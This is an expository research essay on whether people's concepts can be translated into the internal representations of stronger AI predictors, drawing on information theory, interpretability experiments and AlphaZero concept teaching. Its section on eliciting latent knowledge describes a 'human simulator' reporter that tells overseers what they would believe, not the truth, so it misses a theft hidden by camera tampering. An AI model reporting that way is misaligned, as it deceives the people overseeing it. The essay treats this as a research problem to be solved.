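People often rely on imperfect signs of what matters. Suppose half of patients have a condition, and the risk of deterioration depends only on whether a patient has it, at 90% with it and 10% without it. A doctor who judges by a bedside sign that is right 90% of the time forecasts a risk of 82% when the sign is present and 18% when it is absent. The network detects the condition itself from the full chart, so the sign adds nothing to its forecast and the network can drop it.

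| | Doctor tracks infection | Doctor tracks the bedside sign |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's loss | 0.722 bits | 0.680 bits |
| Network's loss | 0.675 | 0.469 |
| Uncertainty about the doctor's concept, given the network's state | 0 | 0.469 |
| Uncertainty about the network's state, given the doctor's concept | 1 | 0.469 |

The sign has predictive value, but nobody could recover it exactly from the network's state. The two cases differ because of why the doctor is worse, not because of the size of the network's advantage.

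Still, *Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) shows that the best predictor with limited memory sorts pasts solely by the futures they imply. If it sorts them without randomness, each of its states is a group of causal states, so any optimal predictor's state determines the limited predictor's state. The doctor who tracks infection is such a predictor, because no other way of dividing the patients into two groups predicts deterioration as well. The doctor who uses the bedside sign is not, since remembering the condition would take no more memory than remembering the sign. A better predictor must therefore keep a person's concepts if that person lacks only memory, but need not if the person lacks information or attends to the wrong thing.

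The network might keep the sign anyway. Still and colleagues prove that predictive accuracy alone does not favour the causal states over larger summaries that predict equally well. Only a penalty on memory would lead the network to discard information it doesn't need for prediction.

A stronger sense of "better" still does not guarantee translation. Blackwell's theorem, discussed in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), states that one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second's relationship to the outcome. The network could imitate the bedside sign by taking the true condition and reversing it at random 10% of the time. The imitation would predict deterioration exactly as well as the real sign but agree with it on only 82% of patients. The network can reproduce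 the statistics of the doctor's concept without being able to determine how the doctor would apply it to a particular patient.

Carrying more information on average is an even weaker advantage. An example from Rauh and colleagues, put in medical terms, has three possible diagnoses. Two need different treatments and the third needs none. One test leaves 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis and another leaves 0.91. But a doctor who uses the less informative test gives the right treatment to 50% of all patients, compared with 37.5% for the more informative test, which mainly helps to recognise the patients who need no treatment. A network can therefore carry more information on average and still do worse on the question that a human concept helps to answer.

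### Natural latents in both directions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which does not assume optimal prediction, guarantees that a latent mediating between two observables determines any latent that can be recovered from either observable alone. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates both directions with a person who models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die and a neural network that models them in some unknown way. The observables are the first 100 numbers and the next 100.

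If some of the network's activations mediate between the two batches, they must encode the die's bias. If some activations can be estimated from either batch alone, the bias must determine them. Such activations might encode how often a 1 or a 2 comes up.

Now suppose the network also detects that odd and even numbers alternate more often than they would by chance. The network can learn this tendency from either batch, but the bias doesn't determine it, because the bias no longer explains everything the batches have in common. The network's concept is a function of the person's only if the person's latents already explain the dependence that the network has found.

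The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observables, which a better predictor may not do. But the proof works within a single distribution, so we can use the better predictor's distribution. A human concept carries over if, under the network's distribution, the two observables give the same value for the concept, and the network has a latent that mediates between them. The network's other predictions can differ from the person's.

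The approximate version of the theorem explains how such a small gain could hide the blood-test pattern. The observables here are the patient's chart and the overnight outcome.

- The doctor's concept of infection leaves 0.047 bits of dependence between the chart and the outcome, which is exactly the network's gain.
- The chart shows whether the patient has the pattern, so it leaves no uncertainty.
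- The outcome says almost nothing about the pattern, and leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about it.

These add up to 1.018 bits, so the theorem allows the doctor to be missing the entire concept.

If we replace the outcome with the next day's chart, which shows the same pattern, the last term falls to zero. A doctor who tracked only infection would leave a full bit of dependence between the two charts unexplained, and would predict the second chart at least 1 bit worse than the network. When both observables reveal a concept, anyone who lacks it predicts worse by about as many bits as the concept contains. Comparing people and models on rich predictions is therefore a better test for missing concepts than comparing them on one outcome.

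Causal states fit the same scheme. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a process's causal state always mediates between its past and future, meaning that the two are independent given that state. The causal state is a natural latent if the future alone also reveals it. For example, in a sequence that cycles through 0, 1 and a random digit, a long enough run of later digits reveals the earlier position in the cycle.

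### Predictive states in trained transformers

No large network predicts optimally, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks keep the states that optimal prediction requires. Shai and colleagues looked for *belief states*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a source's hidden states after seeing a sequence. In the repeating sequence, the belief state after "10" assigns a probability of one half to each of two points in the cycle.

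They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sources with three to five hidden states, then fitted a linear map from the networks' activations to the correct belief states. One source produced two random bits followed by a third that recorded whether they differed. Many of its belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit, but the network represented them differently. Distances between belief states in the network's representation matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

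The full picture appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. One would expect this if training a network to predict the next symbol also teaches it to keep distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, as reported in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed. The best linear maps recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers inserted a different belief state into the later layers, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new state implied, but inserting random belief states had no such effect.

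The researchers chose sources that such models predict well, and they could not rule out that the models represent some other quantity from which belief states can be calculated. The predictions were close to optimal. On four representative sources, the main model predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 symbols.

An individual concept is easier to find if the network represents it separately from others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the networks' activations, even though the networks had room for more. When the processes were not quite independent,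 the networks still began by tracking them separately, which made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other in *Beliefs in feedback*. The transformers represented beliefs about each agent separately, and replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to their target, although this did not work for every process. But blurring the observed behaviour could break the separation and force a network to use more dimensions. If a person's observations are coarser than a model's, their best predictive state could therefore mix beliefs that the model represents separately, rather than being a simpler version of the model's concepts.

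All these experiments test for hidden variables that the researchers built into the data. They support the claim that networks keep what good prediction requires, but they don't show that good prediction requires human concepts.

### When human usage is part of what the model predicts

A model trained on human text needs many human concepts to predict that text well. Suppose the doctor writes "looks unwell" in the notes whenever the bedside sign is present. A network that predicts only deterioration can ignore the sign, but one that also predicts the notes needs it, because patients with the same condition but different signs will have different notes. Each combination of condition and sign implies a different future, so an optimal predictor's state determines both the condition and the sign.

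The argument applies even if the concept is inaccurate. A person's star sign helps to predict what an astrologer will write about them, even though it may be useless for predicting their health. So a predictor of human text can have reason to keep concepts that a better predictor of the physical world would discard.

The protection applies only to distinctions that affect what people write and that the preceding text reveals. It may also weaken if later training rewards success at tasks and no longer rewards predicting text. And the model must retain how people use a concept, so it may end up modeling what people would say, including their mistakes.

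*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether a model picks up a faint influence on the writer of its training text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the nudge switched to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it the directions.

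A linear map from the small model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who fully knew the writer and the ring. The model had learned a variable that provided only about 0.1 bits of evidence per token. Its estimates of the ideal observer's beliefs were much rougher, with an R² of 0.49. A second model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from knowing which one was likely to come next.

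The planted variable came from a language model's activations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human concepts. But it shows that a variable can be nearly invisible in text and still leave a trace in a model that learns to predict that text.

### Concepts in older scientific theories

In science, people can sometimes inspect both a better predictor and the worse one it replaced. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of general relativity, which reduces to Newton's theory of gravity when gravity is weak and objects move slowly. Newton's gravitational force is not one of the basic quantities of general relativity, but in that limit a physicist can calculate it approximately from the curvature of spacetime. The concepts of general relativity cannot always be calculated from Newton's, and his theory leaves 43 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit unexplained.

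The discovery of isotopes resembles the blood-test pattern. About 76% of chlorine atoms are chlorine-35 and 24% are chlorine-37. The isotope determines the element, but knowing that an atom is chlorine leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty about its isotope. Chemists lost little by not knowing an atom's isotope, because the two isotopes react in almost the same way. But a concept that barely improves one set of predictions may be essential for another. In nuclear physics, for example, a uranium atom's isotope determines whether a slow neutron can readily split it.

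Other concepts, such as phlogiston, did not survive. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning released this substance. If so, one could judge how much phlogiston a material contained from how readily it burned or from how much weight it lost. The two measures agree for charcoal, which burns well and leaves little ash, but disagree for metals such as magnesium, which burns fiercely and leaves a residue heavier than the metal. Phlogiston was never redundant across these observables, so the natural-latent theorem did not guarantee that it would carry over to a better theory.

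Part of the concept can still be translated. Materials "rich in phlogiston" were mostly ones that combine readily with oxygen, so a modern chemist can usually work out when an earlier one would have used the phrase. This translates the word's usage and doesn't require phlogiston to exist.

A chemist who had weighed only charcoal and wood would have expected the two measures to agree everywhere, and so would have judged phlogiston likely to last. The test for whether a concept will carry over is only as reliable as the predictions it uses. A concept that looks redundant to people today could fail in the same way if a better predictor finds cases where the concept's usual signs disagree.

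## Finding a translation and teaching it to people

A researcher can prove that a translation exists without knowing how to compute it or how to distinguish it from other functions that fit the same evidence. Even after finding the right function, the researcher may be unable to teach anyone the concept it reveals.

### The cost of computing a translation

If the hospital network's latents are an encrypted copy of the doctor's, the conditional entropy of each given the other is zero. But entropy measures only what would remain uncertain to someone with unlimited computing power. If the cipher is secure and its key has 256 bits, a doctor without the key could do little better than try every key. At 10²⁴ keys a second, that would take more than 10⁴⁵ years.

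Even if a researcher had both the original and encrypted latents for a million patients, a new patient's encrypted latents would look like random noise unless they exactly matched an earlier patient's. A linear map between two sets of 1,000 latents is much easier to learn from such pairs. The map has a million coefficients and each patient supplies 1,000 equations, so 1,000 sufficiently varied patients determine it if there is no noise.

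The network has to turn its encrypted latents into readable forecasts, so its weights must contain the key in some form. A researcher with access to the weights could in principle extract the key, but this might be hard.

To exclude such cases, a theorem must assume a limit on the computation needed for translation, for example that a linear map or a small network can do it. The results on the last layers of language models guarantee a linear map. The natural-latent theorem limits only conditional entropy, so it allows one latent to be an encrypted version of the other.

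If training penalises wasted computation, a predictor is unlikely to scramble its concepts, because encryption takes computation and doesn't improve forecasts. Some translations would still take a lot of computation. For example, the full state of a chess game determines whether White can force a win, so the conditional entropy of that fact given the state is zero. But for most positions, nobody could search all the continuations to find out.

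Checking a translation can also take a lot of work. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a person if running it and translating the output always gives the same answer as translating the input and letting the person reason from there. Every function passes this test for some translation and some way of reasoning. But checking a given translation on every possible picture of 100 black or white pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, comparisons. If ten yes-or-no concepts captured everything relevant in the picture, 1,024 comparisons would be enough, but someone would first have to establish that the concepts did so.

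### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even a translation that takes little computation is hard to identify if a false one fits the same examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to choose actions whose predicted outcomes look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model's latent variables might reflect the tampering even though the predicted video looked fine.

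Suppose the camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault, and researchers train a *reporter* to answer, from the model's latents, whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for situations they can fully understand. Two reporters would fit these answers perfectly. The *direct translator* reads from the latents whether the diamond is there. The *human simulator* works out what the video will show and gives the answer a person watching it would give.

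| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters the vault | There | There | There |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Later: a thief hides the theft with a photograph over the lens | Gone | Gone | There |

More training examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two reporters, and mistakes in the answers would favour the wrong one, the human simulator. If people misjudged 20 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator would disagree with 20 answers and the human simulator with none. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem for language models. If the trainers' answers contain no mistakes, a model that tells the truth and one that tells people what they believe will score equally well.

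This is a failure of identifiability, because the truth and a viewer's belief are different variables that coincide throughout the training data. To separate them, we would have to assume that they sometimes differ in the training data and that the answers follow the truth when they do. Researchers can create some of these cases by staging hidden thefts and giving the people who supply the answers a second camera. This would rule out a reporter that simulates someone watching one camera, but not one that simulates someone watching both. If no person could detect a theft by any means, nobody could supply the correct answer for training, so the assumption fails in the cases that matter most.

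Another proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the model's internal state. A human simulator could exploit this by using that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible worlds consistent with the video, then answering as if that world were real. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly, this strategy is too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters would not help.

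Redundancy could separate the diamond's presence from the viewer's belief without any labels. Suppose a scale under the diamond and an inspection the next morning each reveal whether it is there, even when something is covering the camera. The diamond's presence is then redundant across these two observables, but the viewer's belief is not. By the natural-latent theorem, any latent in the model that mediates between the two observables must determine whether the diamond is there. This method would fail if a thief could fool both the scale and the inspector.

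A simpler ambiguity affects *concept-based models*, which first assign named concepts to an input and then use only those concepts to make a prediction. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model must classify a digit as even or odd using two concepts, "nulla" (Latin for zero) and "unum" (one). It could activate "unum" for pictures of zero and "nulla" for pictures of one, learn to predict "even" from "unum", and still get every answer right. A single picture of a zero labeled "nulla" would reveal the swap, whereas no ordinary training example reveals the human simulator.

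### Alignment without paired examples

Labelled examples show which of one model's latents corresponds to which of another's. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) asked when two models can be matched without any known pairs. Suppose Alice's and Bob's models each represent many photographs as points, but nobody knows which points show the same photograph. The only clues are the distances between points and how densely they are packed.

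The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The data lie close to a smooth, connected surface of limited extent and cover all of it. Any noise is small enough for each observation to have a single nearest point on the surface.
- Each model gives every point on the surface its own coordinates, through a one-to-one function that is smooth in both directions.

Syrota and colleagues measure the distance between two representations along the data surface, not in the model's own coordinates. Measured this way, the distance between two photographs is the same for both models, even if Alice's and Bob's coordinates are stretched or twisted relative to each other. The correct map between their coordinates preserves these distances and the density of the points. It is the only map that does so if and only if the data have no symmetry. A symmetry is a way of moving points around the surface that leaves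 every distance and the overall density unchanged.

In their main example the data lie on a globe, and Bob's globe is Alice's after an unknown rotation.

| Data on the globe | Symmetries | Is the map unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Every rotation and reflection | No |
| One cluster | Rotations about the axis through the cluster, and reflections that keep its centre in place | No |
| Three clusters of different sizes, not on one great circle | None | Yes |

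Syrota and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small change in the data's density can remove every exact symmetry, and that once the data have no symmetry, a small enough change can't create one. Whether the map is unique therefore depends only on the data, not on how either model was trained. Training does matter for methods that measure distances in the models' own coordinates. For example, some joint-embedding models are trained to spread their representations evenly over a sphere, and these methods then can't distinguish the correct map from a rotated one.

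A unique map can still be hard to find. The method looks for the matching that distorts distances least, but there can be many matchings that are better than any similar one without being the best overall. The method therefore starts with an easier problem, matching points by how their distances to all the other points are distributed, and gradually switches to the harder one. The paper doesn't prove that this leads to the right answer. On the globe, solving the easier problem alone recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees for data in three clusters, but the error stayed large for the two symmetric cases.

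They also tested the method on autoencoders, using separate sets of images for the two models. The table shows how often a test image's translated representation was closest to the same image's representation in the other model. "Different priors" means the two models assumed different distributions for their latents. The last column shows the result of a rotation and shift fitted to the correct pairs.

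| Images | Priors | New method | Best earlier method without pairs or labels | Rigid map fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Same (Gaussian) | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Different | 96% | 57% | 51% |
| Clothes | Different | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Faces | Same (Gaussian) | 80% | 57% | 99% |

For clothes, no rigid map could have aligned the models, even one fitted to all the true pairs. The new method found a much more complicated map without using any of those pairs. In another test, it aligned two models of lung tissue trained on different cells. It found the exact match for up to 38% of 10,000 new cells, compared with 0.01% by chance, and a cell of the right type for about 90%.

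The method succeeded in 28 of 35 trials on faces. In the trials that failed, the map sent faces to their mirror images. Flipping every photograph from left to right preserves all the distances and barely changes the distribution of faces. By the theorem, the correct map is unique if the distribution changes at all, but a few thousand photographs may be too few to detect the change. Nearly everything could make sense to a person using one of the failed maps, even though left and right were swapped.

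In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier translated between text-embedding models without examples of the same passage embedded by both. These models turn a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embedded a million passages with one model and a different million with another, then trained networks to translate between the models through a shared space. The training favoured translations that looked like real embeddings, preserved similarities between passages, and returned to the original when translated back.

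The tests covered 20 combinations of source and target model. In 14 of these, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched, but after translation the nearest of 8,192 embeddings was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. The other six are weak evidence for the method, because their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation.

These translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages, and most did much worse on hospital records. For one combination, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, although the average similarity between translated and correct embeddings barely changed (0.83 and 0.82, where 1 means the same direction). The translations were still close to the correct embeddings but had lost the differences between individual patients.

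### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

People can learn a concept even when it can't be translated into concepts they already have. The doctor can't calculate the blood-test pattern from knowledge of infection, but might learn to recognise it from examples and so acquire a new latent.

Chess offers a test of this because programs have long been stronger than people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, represented many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to people.

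AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred in a position with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that distinguished the two, using as few entries as possible, and treated it as a candidate concept. They selected candidates in three stages:

- They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
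- They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in less than 20% of a concept's positions, could learn the concept from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed the last two stages. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

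| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated the bishop to a safer square. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. AlphaZero's detour mattered because the pawn move weakened the king enough for White to benefit from later giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two afterwards.

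Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with these rises and falls it must be at least about 0.32 across concepts. The evidence for improvement is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

The study also had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, as the researchers acknowledge. But the scoring may have missed some learning. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported that grandmasters in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

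A grandmaster whose score improved may still have learned a different concept from AlphaZero's. The players never saw the network's activations or a name for any concept, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be unclear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The selection process also favoured concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

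### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for concepts that only a model has, and teach models new words for human concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might convey any concept, but argue that such descriptions would be hard to combine or reuse, just as it would be hard to discuss houses and houseboats without the word "house".

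One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, the new word meant "give more varied responses". When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original model nearly always said 5 or 7, and had about a 20% chance of finding a random target within 100 guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt greatly increased this chance.

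That experiment taught the model a human concept, while another introduced a word for one of the model's own concepts: responses that it would rate highly. When the model was asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this sense, it rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. The researchers could then read the responses and see, for example, that the highly rated ones used richer language.

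Such a word lets people refer to a model's concept and ask for more or less of it. They still have to work out the word's meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did, and may settle on a meaning that fits the examples but not the concept.

### Testing for a missing concept

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect when people lack a concept that a model uses. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles would expect that moving towards one pole always means moving away from the other. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground brings a traveller closer to both. Depth, the missing concept, breaks the expected relationship between the two distances.

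The test represents concepts as directions in a network's activations and compares two known concepts with directions that a second network has found without labels. The known concepts are *frustrated* if, for example, they oppose each other but an unlabelled direction aligns with both. The comparison gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. This weighted measure distinguished round-Earth simulations from flat-Earth ones, which ordinary geometric similarity did not.

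The researchers also tried the test on real data. For detecting sarcasm in headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the sentiment's intensity. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both cases, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the known ones. The evidence is thin because each result has p = 0.0488 from ten overlapping splits of the data, and the researchers already knew which concept was missing.

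Frustration is a warning sign, not a contradiction, because two quantities that are negatively correlated with each other can both be positively correlated with a third. The test also works only if the missing concept is related to at least two known ones, so it would miss the blood-test pattern, which is independent of infection, the only concept the doctor tracks. Even when the test's warning is correct, people still have to work out what the missing concept is.

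### Understanding proofs found by AI

People can also learn from a machine through mathematics. Suppose an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for years. The proof assistant Lean verifies the proof, and human experts then study and understand it.

The verification would establish that the theorem is true, even if nobody understood the proof. The experts' understanding would be separate evidence that people can follow an argument they had failed to find. It would suggest that people can learn at least some of what stronger systems discover.

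A proof from the system would be much weaker evidence that people can understand its internal concepts. A proof has to use definitions and rules of inference that people and machines share. It would leave out anything in the system's latents that the system could not express in those terms, and a system that did all its reasoning in encrypted form could print the same text. The proof also wouldn't explain why the system tried one approach before another. That sense of which approaches are promising is closer to what the grandmasters were trying to learn from AlphaZero. A comparable test would have mathematicians study several of a system's proofs, then measure whether they got better at predicting its next step on a new problem.

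## Do the assumptions hold between people and stronger models?

None of the theorems described so far applies exactly to a doctor and a hospital's neural network, but their assumptions might hold approximately, or for only some concepts. Researchers have evidence on most of these assumptions, and have also directly measured how much the representations of networks and people overlap.

### Shared observables

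Nearly all the theorems require both agents to predict the same observables, but people and models do not perceive the same things. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can perceive. For example, a tick perceives heat gradients and a bat perceives echoes. A language model's observables are tokens, which contain information about how things look, feel and move only where someone has described those properties.

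Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by language models. The ratings agreed well on qualities that don't depend on the senses, such as how emotionally positive a word is. They agreed less well on sensory qualities, and least on those connected with movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

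The agents must also divide what they observe in the same way. A person looking at a photograph sees a cup and a table, while a network may receive square patches that cut across both. This requirement is easier to meet for natural latents, because the researcher chooses the observables. If both agents can predict what two later photographs will show, those photographs can serve as the observables, however each agent divides them internally. Theorems that rely on sparse effects or preserved distances are less flexible, because their assumptions refer to particular units, such as pixels.

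Today's models agree with one another, and with people, about many things. A common objection is that they agree because they all learn from text and photographs that people chose to make, at human scales and with human instruments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) concedes a related point, that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

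An example in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows how hard it is to separate the world from the human record of it. The paper arranges colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and colour words by how often they occur together in text. Both arrangements roughly match human perception. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so the photographs already reflected human vision.

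For a model that learns from human data, the objection is a reason to expect translation, because the model and people share observables when they share data. The objection does weaken any inference about models that learn mainly from other sources. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still represented many human chess concepts, so it is a partial counterexample. However, chess has one board and one set of rules, so AlphaZero and human players had the same observables from the start.

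### Equal predictions

Language models predict text better than people do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, both at guessing the next token and at assigning probabilities to it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who rarely have to state probabilities for fragments of words, but models have also improved greatly since then.

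Reading times give a less artificial measure, because people slow down at words they don't expect. Psychologists compare the delay at each word with the word's *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gave it. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model's predictions resembled a reader's expectations, its surprisals would predict where the reader slows down.

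In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested several families of models this way. Within each family, the larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. They were too good at predicting words such as names, which still slowed readers down. Oh, Yue and Schuler later found that the effect was strongest for rare words, which larger models learn to predict but people do not.

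Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) replied in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that these comparisons had used only the models' final layers. When they calculated next-word probabilities from earlier layers, larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. A stronger predictor may therefore form something like a person's expectations in its earlier layers, before it reaches its own prediction. This would help translate human expectations into the model's terms, but the model's final predictions still differ from a person's.

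Theorems that assume equal predictions can fail to guarantee a translation if the person and the model disagree even slightly. Translating human concepts into the model's can partly avoid this problem, because the natural-latent theorem also works within the model's own distribution. Translating the model's concepts into human ones can use the same distribution, but then the person's latents have to explain everything the model has found.

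### Latents that explain all the dependence

People have limited memory and attention, so their latents are unlikely to explain everything. In the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, for example, Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it. Hamilton's essays on different subjects therefore share a pattern that a reader who follows only the arguments would miss. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to attribute the disputed essays to Madison.

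A language model can gain from tracking thousands of such habits. If it predicts each token half a bit better than a human reader, it gains 500 bits over a 1,000-token passage. Some of that gap may come from the reader making poor use of what they know. The rest comes from dependence between parts of the text that the reader's latents don't explain, and the natural-latent theorem doesn't guarantee that the concepts behind this part of the gap can be translated into the reader's.

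Such a failure can be temporary. Anyone can understand Hamilton's habit once a statistician has counted the words, and grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's solutions. Whether the assumption holds also depends on whose latents we consider. It is more plausible for human science as a whole than for one person, because a scientist with a computer and a library can account for far more dependence than the same scientist working from memory. A superhuman model would by definition still find something that science had missed.

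In the other direction, the assumption is easy to satisfy, because the full state that a language model carries forward from a text mediates between that text and the model's predictions about what comes next. But this state may contain almost the whole text, so knowing that it determines a human concept is not very informative. A guarantee about a small part of the state would require evidence that this part mediates on its own.

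### Variation and intervention

The theorems about auxiliary variables and interventions require both agents to have learned from enough different conditions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Two agents who examined the filings would be certain to share the concept of magnetisation only if both had used a magnet or learned from someone who had.

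People intervene on the world from infancy, while language models mostly begin by training on text about what others did. Xu and colleagues found that models match people least on qualities connected with movement, which fits this difference but doesn't establish that it causes the mismatch.

The amount of data also seems to affect how closely models agree. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words. Pairs of models agreed more closely on the more frequent words. The pattern was consistent with an error proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a quarter as frequent would have twice the error. If the same holds for concepts in general, agreement will be weakest on rare ones, which may include many that a superhuman model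 learns and people do not.

A stronger model may learn from much more variation than any person does, for example by playing millions of games or reading millions of patients' records. But the theorems compare models of the same settings, so only variation that both agents have learned from counts. More data also can't establish that an intervention acts on one latent in each mind.

### Near-optimal learning

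The results on causal states and on competent agents apply to agents that are optimal or nearly optimal. If a model outperforms a person on the same evidence, the person is not an optimal predictor, so these results can't show that the person has the model's concepts. They might show that the model has the person's concepts, if the model is close enough to optimal.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in a case where the right concept is known. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. When they searched for a formula that fitted these outputs, the result was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another.

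An optimal predictor of the whole orbit would have to track enough information to determine the planet's acceleration, because anyone who knows the future path can calculate the acceleration from it. The force also depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its path. So the network may have been further from optimal than its accuracy suggested, or it may have tracked the acceleration in a form that brief further training could not extract.

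Accurate short-term predictions need very little physics. In an hour the Earth travels about 107,000 km, and the Sun's gravity pulls it only about 38 km off a straight line. A predictor that ignored gravity would get the next hour's movement wrong by less than 0.04%. This illustrates why a good score on the next observation is weak evidence that a predictor has the concepts needed to predict the whole future.

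Vafa and colleagues' network learned only from orbits, whereas a language model can reproduce Newton's law because people wrote it down. This is another case where the concept comes from a shared source of data.

### Measuring agreement between networks

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

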